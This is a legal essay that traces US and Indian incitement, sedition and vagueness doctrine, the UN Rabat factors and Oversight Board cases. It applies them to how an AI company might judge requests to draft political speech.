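The state can punish only the speech that is least likely to have any effect. Punishment becomes lawful when the probability of harm reaches S divided by G, which is 1 in 50,000 for the revolution. If a judge decides that a revolution would be ten times worse, the threshold drops to 1 in 500,000. A judge who thinks the harm is grave enough can therefore justify punishing almost any advocacy of it, however feeble.

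Part of the problem is that the formula leaves out how much imprisoning the speakers would reduce the chance of harm. Suppose that jailing the eleven leaders would reduce the chance of a revolution from 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000. The benefit is then 10 units, not 100, which is less than the loss of speech, so the convictions should fail. Hand's phrase "necessary to avoid the danger" leaves room for this correction, but the plurality did not estimate how much the convictions would reduce the danger.

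The plurality was also unclear about which event's probability it was weighing. Chief Justice Vinson rejected success, or the probability of success, as the criterion, because even a doomed attempt at revolution would do serious damage. So the relevant probability had to be the chance of an attempt. But a failed uprising does much less harm than the loss of the government, so a judge who combines the chance of an attempt with the harm of a success will overstate the risk of either event. Vinson did not put figures on the probability or the harm. He relied on the party's discipline and "the inflammable nature of world conditions", and he conceded that the standard was no "neat, mathematical formulary".

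Justice William Douglas, who had dissented, was still angry eighteen years later. In *Brandenburg*, he looked back over the whole line of cases and wrote that the threats had been "always puny and made serious only by judges" who were nervous of criticism. Douglas was harsh on Vinson, but he identified a real weakness in tests that depend on prediction, because a judge with no evidence about probability estimates it from his or her own anxiety.

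### *Yates* and *Brandenburg*

The Court retreated in *Yates v. United States* (1957), when it reviewed the convictions of fourteen Communist leaders in California. Without overruling *Dennis*, Justice John Marshall Harlan read the statute as applying only to people who urge others to do something, now or later, rather than just to believe something. The trial judge had let the jury convict the defendants for advocating overthrow as an idea, so the Court threw out all fourteen convictions. It ordered acquittals for five defendants and allowed new trials for the rest.

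This brought the law partway back to Hand's 1917 opinion, because prosecutors now had to point to words that called for action. But a call for action in the distant future was still punishable. The distinction between action and belief is also hard to apply to a doctrine that says workers will one day have to fight, because a teacher who convinces students of it has given them a reason to fight.

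*Brandenburg* concerned a speech about violence that might happen in the distant future. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, around a burning cross. In a speech, Brandenburg said that if the government went on suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". He also announced a march on Congress for the Fourth of July. Only the participants and the film crew were present. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law much like the one California had used against Whitney.

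The Supreme Court reversed the conviction without dissent and overruled *Whitney*. Its short, unsigned opinion presents the new test as a principle that earlier cases had already established, citing *Dennis*. This overstates the support *Dennis* gives, because the plurality in that case had refused to judge a threat by how immediate it was.

The state must prove that the speaker intended a crime, that the crime was imminent, and that it was likely to happen. Suppose an opponent of the dam from the first section stands at the gate of the building site and tells forty angry people with bolt cutters to cut the fence now. His speech meets all three parts of the test. If he was joking and the crowd took him literally, he didn't intend a crime. He might instead tell them to cut the fence if the council approves the dam next spring, in which case the crime isn't imminent. And if he tells only three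 friends, who have heard it many times and are on their way home, the crime isn't likely.

The Court did not define any part of the test, however. It struck down Ohio's law because the law covered "mere advocacy", so it did not have to decide how soon lawless action must follow to be imminent, or how probable it must be to be likely. A textbook commentary, also called *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, attributes the result to Brandenburg's conditional wording, since "might have to be" falls short of a call for immediate violence. This is a sensible reading of the speech, but the justices did not give it as their reason.

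In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), police were clearing a street after an anti-war demonstration on a university campus when a sheriff heard Gregory Hess say, with an obscenity, that they would take the street later. The state convicted him of disorderly conduct because his words had a tendency to lead to violence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Hess had not been addressing any particular person or group, and "later" meant at worst an illegal act at some indefinite time. A return to the street was therefore not "imminent", even though the demonstrators were still standing beside it.

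*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) was a harder case because the speaker mentioned violence. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, were boycotting white merchants. Volunteers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers, which organisers read aloud at meetings. Charles Evers, a leader of the civil rights group NAACP, told one audience that people who broke the boycott would have their necks broken. The merchants sued for their lost business and won more than a million dollars in the state courts.

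The Supreme Court set that judgment aside. Evers's speeches were mostly an appeal for unity, and strong language in a spontaneous speech did not by itself amount to incitement. Some boycott breakers suffered violence, including shots fired into a house, but this happened weeks or months after the first disputed speech. Justice John Paul Stevens added that if violence had followed directly, Evers's liability would have been a substantial question.

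That remark helps a court, which hears the case years later and knows what happened, but it gives little guidance to someone who has to judge the speech as it happens. It also means two speakers who say the same thing with the same intent can face different legal risks because one had a rowdier audience.

### Words against effects

Applying Hand's 1917 test means interpreting a text, while applying Holmes's test of the same period means predicting what an audience will do. For example, one leaflet about the dam might read, "Anyone who stops those bulldozers will be a hero to this valley," and another, "It is your duty to pour sand into the fuel tanks."

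Under Hand's test, the hero leaflet is lawful even if someone hands it to forty people with sandbags, because it praises sabotage without urging it. The sand leaflet is unlawful even if its only readers are retired people in the next county who will throw it away. A judge applying Holmes's test could reverse both results, because the hero leaflet might create a clear and present danger at the gate and the sand leaflet creates none in the next county.

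Hand's test therefore permits some dangerous speech and would punish some that is harmless. Its advantage is that an author can check a leaflet before printing it, and judges who disagree can at least point to the same sentence. Under Holmes's test, the author has to predict how the audience will react. A judge has to do the same with the help of testimony, and an AI company would too, since it usually sees the draft but not the audience.

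The standard objection to Hand is Mark Antony's funeral speech in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. Brutus and the other assassins let Antony speak on condition that he doesn't blame them. He technically complies, repeatedly calling Brutus "an honourable man" and saying he would wrong Brutus if he stirred the crowd to mutiny. But he also shows the crowd Caesar's wounds and reads them a will that leaves money to every citizen. By the end they are running off to burn the assassins' houses, yet a judge who looked only for a sentence urging arson would have to acquit Antony.

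Hand wrote that a speaker can counsel an act "by indirection", and that a court should start from the literal meaning of the words but judge them by their "full import". Nobody who hears Antony's whole speech thinks he is praising Brutus. By the fifth or sixth repetition, "honourable" means the opposite, and a listener can explain how the text produces that meaning. Hand could therefore convict Antony for what his words meant in that setting, without convicting every mourner whose eulogy happened to anger a crowd.

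This answer saves the test but makes it less precise. Judges who look for implied meaning must consider the occasion and the audience, and they may find implications the speaker never intended. Debs had told his audience in Canton that he had to be prudent and might not be able to say all he thought. Holmes took this as an invitation to infer that Debs meant more than he said. Debs may have intended that, or he may simply have been describing the limits on speech in wartime Ohio. Hand's safeguard is to require that the implication come from particular words in which a reasonable reader could find direct advocacy of the crime. That rules out convictions based on atmosphere alone, but many borderline speeches remain.

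Two decisions about Donald Trump show that the difficulty remains under *Brandenburg*. At a 2016 rally in Louisville, Trump told the crowd to get some protesters "out of here", and members of the crowd shoved them. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the protesters' incitement claim in 2018 because Trump's words did not mention violence and he had added that nobody should hurt them. In February 2022 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, let lawsuits over Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 go forward. Trump had told that crowd to march "peacefully", but also to "fight like hell", and Mehta found it plausible that the speech as a whole was an implicit call for lawless action. He did not decide whether the evidence proved the claims, but he gave Trump's spoken disclaimer much less weight than the Sixth Circuit had.

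The *Brandenburg* test combines elements of both traditions. "Directed to inciting" resembles Hand's demand for a call to action, while imminence and likelihood come from Holmes and Brandeis. The state must prove both parts. Antony would probably lose under this test, since the riot follows his speech at once. But a prosecutor would have to prove intent from the speech, because Antony makes his plainest confession, "Mischief, thou art afoot", after the crowd has left the stage, when only the theatre audience can hear him.

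### Relationships, verbs and states of mind

Since 2010 the Supreme Court has decided three cases that bear on the boundary without changing the *Brandenburg* test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. The US government had designated the PKK a terrorist organisation, and federal law makes it a crime to give such an organisation "material support", including training and expert advice. *Brandenburg* would easily protect these lessons, since they would not incite anyone to break the law.

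The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. It emphasised that Americans could still praise the PKK or argue its case independently, but not in coordination with the group or under its direction. The Court reasoned that help with lawful activities might free resources for violent ones and make the group look more legitimate. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw no adequate evidence that teaching people to petition the UN would have that result. The rule depends on whom the speaker is working with and whether the speaker knows what that organisation is, so no one has to classify the message. Coordination is a more definite test than "tendency", but the text itself gives little evidence of it.

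*United States v. Hansen* (2023) concerned a law against anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen to enter or live in the country illegally. Prosecutors charged Helaman Hansen under it after he took nearly $2 million from immigrants by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. Read in their everyday sense, the words could also cover a grandmother who tells an undocumented grandson that she hopes he will stay. The Court, by seven votes to two, gave them a specialised meaning from criminal law, which covers only a person who purposely solicits or helps a particular violation. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had rewritten the statute to save it, and that ordinary people would still read the words in their everyday sense. Her objection applies with more force to a company's terms of use, which often contain words like "encourage" and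 "promote" but have no long history of criminal law from which customers could learn that the words have a narrower meaning.

The last of the three, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), concerned threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwelcome Facebook messages to a singer he didn't know, and Colorado convicted him based only on how a reasonable person would take them. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to show he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his messages would come across as threats of violence. Justice Elena Kagan explained that incitement requires a stronger form of intent because it is so close to ordinary political argument. Without that requirement, dissenters who had no wish to cause a crime would stay silent for fear of misjudging their audience.

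Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed to that passage in 2024, when the Court declined to hear the case of DeRay Mckesson. Mckesson had organised a protest in Baton Rouge at which an unidentified person threw an object that injured a police officer, and a lower court had allowed the officer to sue him for negligence. Sotomayor wrote that, after *Counterman*, negligence could not be enough to make someone liable for incitement.

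Adding an intent requirement protects careless and misunderstood speakers, but it also requires the judge to determine what the speaker intended, which the words may not reveal. The table shows what a judge applying each test can learn from the speech itself and what has to come from other sources.

| Test | What the judge looks for in the words | What the judge must know besides |
|---|---|---|
| Hand in *Masses* (1917) | A call to break the law as a duty or an interest | Enough about the occasion to recognise an indirect call |
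| *Schenck* and *Debs* (1919) | A tendency to cause the forbidden harm | Who the audience was, whether the country was at war, and what the speaker intended |
| Holmes's dissent in *Abrams* (1919) | An opinion or exhortation that could cause the harm | Whether the harm was immediate, or whether it was the speaker's actual aim |
| *Gitlow* (1925) | Membership of a class of speech that the legislature has banned | Very little, and nothing about the likely effect |
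| Brandeis in *Whitney* (1927) | Advocacy of lawbreaking | Whether the harm was serious and whether there was time to answer the speaker |
| *Dennis* (1951) | Advocacy of violent overthrow | The speaker's intent, the gravity and probability of the harm, and the value of the lost speech |
| *Yates* (1957) | A call to act, as opposed to a call to believe | Whether the speaker intended the overthrow |
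| *Brandenburg* (1969) | A call for lawless action, which may be implicit | The speaker's intent, how soon the crime would follow, and how likely it was |
| *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) | Training, advice or other help, even if peaceful | Whether the speaker coordinated with a banned group and knew what it was |
| *Hansen* (2023) | Solicitation of, or help with, a particular violation | Whether the speaker's purpose was to bring that violation about |
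| *Counterman* (2023), for threats | A statement that people would take as a threat of violence | Whether the speaker was aware of that risk and went ahead |

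## How do courts and review boards use context to judge political speech?

Under a *context test*, a court or review board judges speech by its speaker, audience, setting and likely effect as well as its words. The *Brandenburg* rule is partly a context test, since a judge must consider how soon a crime would follow and how likely it was. India's Supreme Court adopted a looser test in 1962, and experts convened by the United Nations wrote a more detailed one in 2012. The board that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions has applied the UN test to heads of government.

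### Sedition in India

India's colonial government made sedition a crime in 1870. Section 124A of the Indian Penal Code punished anyone who brought the government into hatred or contempt, or excited "disaffection" towards it. Read literally, the section covered most effective criticism of a government, and India kept it after independence.

In May 1953 Kedar Nath Singh gave a speech in a village in Bihar on behalf of the Forward Communist Party. He called the police detectives in his audience dogs and called the ruling Congress party thugs. He said his party believed in a coming revolution, not in voting, and that the flames of that revolution would reduce capitalists, landlords and Congress leaders to ashes. A magistrate sentenced him to a year in prison.

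When the case reached India's Supreme Court, two precedents conflicted. A 1942 decision required at least a tendency to cause public disorder, while a 1947 decision from the Privy Council in London held that stirring up bad feeling was enough. In *Kedar Nath Singh vs State Of Bihar*, Sinha (1962) chose the 1942 reading because the other would have made the sedition section unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Hansen* in much the same way. After 1962, sedition in India required incitement to violence or an "intention or tendency to create disorder", and strongly worded criticism alone was lawful.

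"Tendency" is a broad standard, and American judges had used it to jail opponents of the First World War. The Court also did not show how to apply its test. Singh's lawyers had attacked the whole section without arguing that his words fell outside a narrower version of it, so Sinha dismissed his appeal and sent three related cases back to the High Court. A police officer could not learn from the judgment whether predicting a revolution, without giving a date or instructions, has a tendency to create disorder.

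Human Rights Watch (2016) found that police "routinely ignore or defy" the Court's limits when they file sedition cases. *A Decade of Darkness* (2022), a database compiled by the Indian news site Article 14, counts about 13,000 people accused of sedition between 2010 and 2021. Between 3,000 and 9,000 of them were protesters against a single nuclear plant, so the total is a poor guide to how often police charged individual speakers. The individual cases are more informative. Police in Kerala charged seven people who had not stood for the national anthem, and someone elsewhere faced sedition charges after asking for ventilators in a hospital. In one case, police arrested someone 30 minutes after they shared a post, which left little time to find out who had read it.

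Courts convicted 13 of the 126 people whose trials had ended, or about 10%. Article 14 gives the conviction rate as 0.1% because it divides the convictions by everyone accused. The accused spent an average of 50 days in custody before a trial court granted bail, and up to 200 if they had to go to a High Court. Nearly all of those Article 14 interviewed had sold land, jewellery or livestock, or gone into debt, to pay for lawyers and bail.

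Part of the explanation is procedural. Under an earlier Supreme Court judgment, police must open a case whenever a complaint discloses an offence serious enough for arrest without a warrant, so nobody considers the context until after the arrest. A newer code gives police discretion to make preliminary inquiries in some cases, but then the officers who misapplied the test for decades will be the first to apply it. LiveLaw's *Centre's Undertaking To Reconsider Sedition Law Not Binding On Parliament* (2026) reports a lawyer's objection that such discretion is dangerous.

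### Suspension and replacement

In May 2022, India's government told the Supreme Court that it would reconsider section 124A, the country's sedition law. In *S.G. Vombatkere Versus Union of India* (2022), the court put pending sedition trials and appeals on hold and said it expected governments to file no new cases. According to ThePrint, sedition cases fell by nearly 75% that year, while cases under India's main anti-terrorism law rose by 23%. Police may have switched charges, though the figures don't prove it, so the fall in sedition cases isn't a reliable measure of how many more people could speak freely.

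The suspension also delayed the cases of some of the people it was supposed to protect. Supreme Court Observer's *Sedition in abeyance, but not in limbo* describes a man, reportedly in custody for 17 years, whose appeal had stalled because sedition was one of several charges. In May 2026 the Court clarified that a sedition case may proceed if the accused does not object. In July the Madhya Pradesh High Court held that the suspension does not stop trials on other charges, as Pahwa (2026) reported in *Supreme Court's Direction To Keep Sedition Charge In Abeyance*.

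Parliament replaced the whole penal code from July 2024. The new code has no offence called sedition, but section 152, reproduced in the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Law of Sedition* (2024), punishes anyone who "purposely or knowingly" excites secession, armed rebellion or "subversive activities", or who "encourages feelings of separatist activities". The maximum penalty is life imprisonment. Section 152 improves on its predecessor, section 124A, by requiring a guilty state of mind. But its clause about feelings does not mention violence or disorder, which the Court had used to limit the earlier section.

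India's High Courts have disagreed about how to read section 152 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita. Several of the disputes arose from Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. SCC Online's *Bombay High Court refuses to quash FIR against teacher over mocking posts* describes a teacher who responded to praise for the operation in a WhatsApp group with a laughing emoji, then posted a video of the Indian flag burning. The court held that section 152 applied. Rajasthan's High Court, by contrast, required deliberate action with malicious intent, according to ThePrint's *‘Not a sword against dissent’*. The Allahabad High Court (2025) thought that one man's tweets could harm public harmony if any section of society misunderstood them, which makes a speaker responsible for how even the least careful reader interprets a post. Bar and Bench's *Section 152 Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita* reports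 that the same court held later that year that forwarding a post saying "Pakistan Zindabad" ("long live Pakistan") was not an offence under the section.

These cases differ in their facts, so some of the variation may be justified. But the courts also disagree about whether malice is necessary and whose reaction counts, so a speaker can't know in advance which standard a court will apply.

The Supreme Court has not settled the challenge to either section. In 2023 it referred the challenge to section 124A to a larger bench, which has not yet been formed. The Leaflet's *This week at the Supreme Court* reports that S.G. Vombatkere, the retired general who brought the first challenge, has also challenged section 152. At a hearing in February 2026, the chief justice said that the government's promise to reconsider sedition could not bind Parliament, and that the Court should let a new law operate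 for a few years before intervening.

Britain, which had introduced the offence of sedition in India, abolished it in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2009 and in Scotland in 2010. India's Law Commission noted the abolition in its review of section 124A, as Index on Censorship reported. British prosecutors can still charge someone who encourages a particular crime, and a separate offence of encouraging terrorism, created in 2006, requires courts to consider the circumstances in which a statement was published as well as its contents. Abolition therefore removed an offence against the government's reputation, but courts still need to judge context.

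### The Rabat factors

The UN version of the test comes from an October 2012 meeting in Rabat, Morocco, part of a project that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) organised and about 45 experts took part in. They were interpreting a treaty that requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The resulting Rabat Plan of Action is not legally binding. The plan, as it appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), complains that real incitement goes unpunished while states use vague incitement laws against minorities, a complaint many readers of the Indian cases would recognise.

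For speech to count as a crime, the experts proposed looking at six factors:

- *Context*: the social and political situation when the speech was made and spread.
- *Speaker*: the person's standing, especially with the audience.
- *Intent*: negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- *Content and form*: how provocative and direct the speech was, its style, and the kind of arguments it used.
- *Extent*: how public the speech was, how far it reached, and whether the audience could act on it.
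- *Likelihood, including imminence*: a reasonable probability that the speech would lead to action against the target group, through a fairly direct causal link.

It is unclear how the six factors fit together. According to a one-page summary of the plan from OHCHR (2022), a statement must meet all six to be a crime. That makes sense for intent or likelihood, which a prosecutor can prove or fail to prove, but less sense for context, because every speech has one and the plan does not say what kind is bad enough to meet the test. A court has to weigh context and use it to interpret the other factors.

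The experts called an independent judiciary vital to the process, but OHCHR's *Threshold test on hate speech now available in 32 languages* quotes an official who recommends the test to "any social media company" deciding whether to restrict a post.

### Trump, Hun Sen and the Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, set up the Oversight Board as a panel of outside experts to review its decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, while its policy recommendations do not.

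On 6 January 2021, while rioters were still inside the US Capitol, Donald Trump posted a video telling them to go home. He also said the election had been stolen and told them, "We love you. You're very special." A second post, later that afternoon, called his supporters great patriots. Facebook removed both posts and blocked him, first for a day and then indefinitely.

The Board upheld the block in May 2021. It found that the posts had broken Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence, and it used the Rabat factors to decide whether the restriction was proportionate. A riot was under way after months of false claims about the election. The speaker was the president, with at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram. His posts praised the rioters and repeated the claim that had brought them there, though they also asked for peace.

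The Board said it could not be certain what Trump intended, but that he probably knew or should have known his words might encourage violence. The Rabat experts would not have accepted that as enough for a criminal conviction. The Board weighed the six factors together, so strong evidence on five could make up for doubt about the sixth. This approach is easier to defend when the penalty is a lost account than when it is a criminal conviction. The Board also objected to a suspension with no end date and told Facebook to choose a proportionate one, and Facebook settled on two years.

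Even this Board lacked some of the facts. It sent Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven, including one about how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. Only Facebook knew the answer, which bears directly on extent.

The Board and Meta disagreed over a speech by Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. In the speech, streamed on his Facebook page in January 2023, he told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the courts and a bat, and threatened to send gangsters to their homes. Meta concluded that the video broke its rule on inciting violence but left it up as newsworthy. The Board overruled Meta in June, relying partly on Hun Sen's power and his government's record of violence against the opposition. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took the video down but refused to suspend the accounts.

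Meta and the Board disagreed partly about which situation counted as the context for Hun Sen's speech, though there was little dispute about what he had said or who he was. Meta's policy on public figures who incite violence during civil unrest suited short events, such as a riot lasting one afternoon. The Board wanted the policy to cover countries where the state suppresses dissent all the time, so unrest may never occur. Two bodies can apply the same list of factors to the same video and reach different verdicts if the list includes no time period to consider.

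### What an AI company can see

Suppose a White House aide had asked a chatbot to draft Trump's video message that afternoon. The aide might have requested a short statement telling supporters to go home peacefully, acknowledging their anger about the election and saying that the president loves them. A model without access to the day's news would have treated this as an attempt to calm people down. The Board decided the case based on the riot, the speaker and the audience, none of which was in the text.

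An AI company is regularly in this position because its model writes the text before anyone delivers it. The table combines the Rabat factors and the elements of *Brandenburg* because they overlap, but it lists likelihood and imminence separately.

| Fact | Test | What the company knows when the model writes | What may reveal more later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political context | Rabat | What the user describes, plus any news the model looks up | News reports about the event |
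| Speaker | Rabat | Account details and whatever role the user claims; the speaker may be someone else | A published name, or identity and payment checks |
| Intent | Both | The stated purpose and the instructions | Other requests from the account, and what the user did with the text |
| Content, including any call to break the law | Both | The whole draft, though not later edits | The published version |
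| Extent | Rabat | How many versions the user requested, and any audience mentioned | Views and copies, which a platform can count better |
| Imminence | Both | Any date or place in the request | When the speech took place, and to whom |
| Likelihood of harm | Both | Very little beyond the user's description of the audience | Whether anyone acted on it |

Only the content row is close to complete at the start. The company can ask the user for more, but it often can't check the answer. For example, a man who wants to threaten his opponents can say he is writing a play, and the company may be unable to tell him from a playwright.

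The later facts have their own drawbacks. The company can check account history at once, if it has kept it, but the text may be published on a service it doesn't monitor or read aloud at a rally. Someone then has to connect the speech to the conversation that produced it, and by that time the company can suspend the account but can't retrieve the text. The company may also be tempted to judge how likely the speech was to cause harm by whether harm followed, a problem *Claiborne Hardware* also left for speakers with unruly audiences.

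### Drafts and instructions

A good reply to all this is that an AI company sees evidence that a court judging a finished speech usually lacks. An opponent of the dam might ask an AI for a speech to give at the site on Saturday. The first draft criticises the planning process. The user then asks for something angrier and mentions that people will be bringing bolt cutters. After the second draft, the user asks for an ending that sends the crowd through the fence at six, when the guards change shift.

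Those instructions supply most of what *Brandenburg* requires. They identify the crime, the time and an audience equipped to commit it, and the user has twice rejected a draft that stopped short of urging it. Holmes had to infer Schenck's intent from a mailing, whereas this user stated the speech's purpose when requesting it. If the final version said only "at six o'clock, we will finish what we came for", a court with only a recording might argue at length about what that meant, but the company would know from the user's instructions.

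An account's other requests can also help clarify an ambiguous one. The meaning of a single appeal to "take back the valley" may be clearer if the same account spent the previous hour asking how to disable a bulldozer.

This evidence is strongest when the user is candid. Someone who knows that the company reads conversations can request a harmless speech and add the last line by hand. Drafts are also weaker evidence of intent than they seem, because people try out things in private that they would never say to a crowd, and many discard what they wrote. The Indian police charged people over posts that at least one other person had seen, but a company reviewing drafts may penalise a user for a speech that is never given.

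Learned Hand refused to hold earlier issues of *The Masses* against the August one, which suggests a limit on the context a company should use. It could fairly use the bolt-cutter message to interpret the ending the user requested ten minutes later, because both concern the same speech. It would have much less reason to use an angry conversation last spring about the dam.

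## When is a rule about speech too vague?

An American court will refuse to enforce a law if ordinary readers cannot tell what it forbids. Lawyers call such a law *void for vagueness*. The doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, so it limits governments, not AI companies. But judges applying it have explained why some wordings are clear enough and others are not, and a company can check its draft policies against those explanations.

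### The current rate of wages

The standard test for vagueness comes from a dispute over builders' pay. An Oklahoma law required state contractors to pay their workers at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the job. Each day of violation was a separate offence, punishable by a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in jail. The state's labour commissioner told a company building bridges near the town of Cleveland that it was paying labourers $3.20 a day when the current rate was $3.60, and he threatened to prosecute.

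In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held the law void because people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning" and would disagree about how to apply it. The law didn't specify whether the "current rate" meant the lowest, highest or average wage. The commissioner's survey found that employers around the town paid from $3.00 to $4.05, while the company's 25 labourers earned between $3.20 and $6.50. "Locality" was also unclear. The Court thought two men walking away from a bridge would probably not agree on where they had left its locality. Oklahoma's courts had defined the word as "neighborhood" or "near the place", which are also uncertain.

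The facts in that dispute were easy to observe, but the commissioner had a list of wages and still could not say which was the current rate. A rule can therefore be vague even when the enforcer can easily observe the facts, and giving the enforcer more information doesn't fix that.

The Court did not require numbers, however. It had upheld laws whose words had a technical meaning known in the trade, or a settled meaning in the common law, even when people might disagree about matters of degree. It also said that "locality" might be definite enough in a law without criminal penalties.

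### Noise outside a school

In April 1969 about 200 people demonstrated beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, in support of Black students whose complaints the principal had not acted on. Police arrested 40 of them, including Richard Grayned, who was fined $25 under each of two city ordinances. One forbade anyone near a school in session from wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" the session.

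Justice Thurgood Marshall used the case, *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), to set out three harms that vague laws cause:

- *No fair warning.* People who would have obeyed a clear law break a vague one by accident.
- *Arbitrary enforcement.* Police, judges and juries end up making policy case by case, according to their own views.
- *Avoidance of lawful speech.* People who can't see where the line is stay well back from it, and give up things the law allows.

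The first two harms correspond to the clarity and consistency tests for a usage policy. The third is a *chilling effect*.

Marshall thought the question was close, but he upheld the noise ordinance. It applied only during school hours, next to a school, and to people who acted wilfully. The phrase "tends to disturb" worried him, and he accepted it only because he expected Illinois courts to require proof that the noise had disrupted classes or was about to. A court can judge that by comparison with an ordinary school day. A year earlier, the Court had struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against groups who behaved on the pavement in a manner "annoying to persons passing by", which made a violation depend on who happened to pass.

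Grayned was also fined under a more precise ordinance, which banned picketing within 150 feet of a school from half an hour before classes until half an hour after. But the Court struck it down because it exempted labour disputes and so treated pickets differently according to their subject.

Even a clear law can be *overbroad*, meaning it prohibits a substantial amount of speech that people have a right to engage in. A good example is the Los Angeles airport's ban on all "First Amendment activities" in its terminal, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1987. Read literally, the ban covered talking, reading and wearing a campaign button. A vague rule, such as Cincinnati's ban on annoying behaviour, can be fixed with a better definition, but the only way to fix an overbroad rule is to forbid less. Anthropic's 2024 ban on advocating any "issue or position" was mostly overbroad, so a definition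 would not have fixed it.

### What counts as "political"?

Minnesota used to forbid people to wear badges, buttons or any other "political insignia" when they went to vote. In 2010 Andrew Cilek arrived to vote wearing a "Please I.D. Me" button and a T-shirt with the words "Don't Tread on Me" and the logo of the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative group. He alleged that officials turned him away.

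Minnesota banned political apparel at polling places and, days before an election, sent officials a list of examples to clarify what counted as "political". In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court found three categories on the list clear: the name of a party, the name of a candidate, and support for or opposition to a ballot question. It objected to two broader categories, "issue oriented material" designed to influence voting and material promoting a group with "recognizable political views". The state defined an "issue" as any subject on which a candidate or party on the ballot had taken a stance. The Court reasoned that to apply this definition fairly, an official would have to keep a "mental index" of the positions of every candidate and party on the ballot.

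At the hearing, the justices asked the state's lawyer about particular shirts. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces the answers as Chief Justice John Roberts recounted them:

| Shirt | The state's answer |
|---|---|
| "All Lives Matter" | Could be perceived as political |
| The name of the National Rifle Association | Banned |
| A rainbow flag | Allowed, unless an issue on the ballot related to gay rights |
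| The text of the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms | Banned |
| The text of the First Amendment, on free speech | Allowed |

The Court struck the ban down by seven votes to two. It relied on the First Amendment rather than the vagueness doctrine, but its reasoning was about vagueness. Because a polling place isn't a public forum, Minnesota faced an easier test than usual. It could restrict what people wore there as long as the restriction was reasonable and didn't favour one side. The Court accepted that a state may want a calm place to vote, but the ban still failed for lack of "objective, workable standards".

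Roberts praised a California law as a better model, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. The law bans displaying a candidate's name or likeness, or a ballot measure's number, title, subject or logo. An official can enforce most of this by comparing a voter's shirt with the ballot. But a plain red cap worn to support Donald Trump displays none of these things, and everyone in the queue would still understand it.

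Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, wanted to ask Minnesota's supreme court for a definitive reading of the law before the Court ruled. According to Howe (2018), in *Court strikes down Minnesota ban on “political” apparel at the polls*, she thought this would probably remove the hypothetical problems the majority relied on. She had a point about the evidence, since answers to a judge's hypotheticals don't show how often officials disagreed at real polling places. But if the state's lawyer, with months to prepare, could not explain why one amendment was political and another wasn't, a volunteer poll worker was unlikely to do better.

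### "Grossly offensive" messages in India

In November 2012 Mumbai shut down after Bal Thackeray, the founder of the Hindu nationalist party Shiv Sena, died. A young woman in a nearby town questioned the shutdown on Facebook, and a friend liked the post. Police arrested both. The arrests led a law student, Shreya Singhal, to challenge section 66A of India's Information Technology Act, which carried up to three years in prison.

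Section 66A covered electronic messages that were "grossly offensive" or menacing. It also covered messages that the sender knew were false and sent persistently to cause annoyance, inconvenience, insult or ill will, among other things. A third part covered messages meant to annoy recipients or to mislead them about where the messages came from.

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court struck down the whole section. The law defined none of its main terms, and readers may disagree about whether a message is annoying or amusing. Justice Rohinton Nariman's best evidence came from two British cases. In one, the House of Lords ruled that a man's racist telephone messages to his MP's office were grossly offensive, after lower courts had found them offensive but not grossly offensive. In the other, a court convicted a man of sending a menacing message after he joked on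 Twitter about blowing up an airport, and the High Court quashed the conviction. Nariman reasoned that if experienced judges could disagree so completely about the same words, the police and the public had no usable standard.

This is closer to a measurement than anything in *Mansky*, because the judges had actually disagreed about the same facts. But two cases that reached the higher courts are a poor sample. People appeal when a case is close, so appeals make almost any rule look less consistent than it is.

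Nariman also found the section overbroad, and he explained why by distinguishing discussion, advocacy and incitement. People may discuss or advocate any cause, however unpopular, and the state may restrict speech only when it reaches incitement. This resembles the American scheme, but Nariman did not require an imminent crime. He kept the elastic word "tendency" from India's 1962 sedition judgment, allowing laws against incitement that merely tends to cause public disorder.

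The government assured the Court that it would apply section 66A sensibly, but the Court refused to rely on this because a later government need not keep the promise. The police went on using the section even after the Court struck it down. In 2021 the People's Union for Civil Liberties, an Indian rights group, told the Court that 745 cases under it were still pending in eleven states.

### California's deepfake laws

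In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement and labelled it as parody. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and, according to the first order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, boasted of four years under "the ultimate deep state puppet". Elon Musk shared the video on X, where his post drew more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on deceptive election media, and Kohls sued within minutes.

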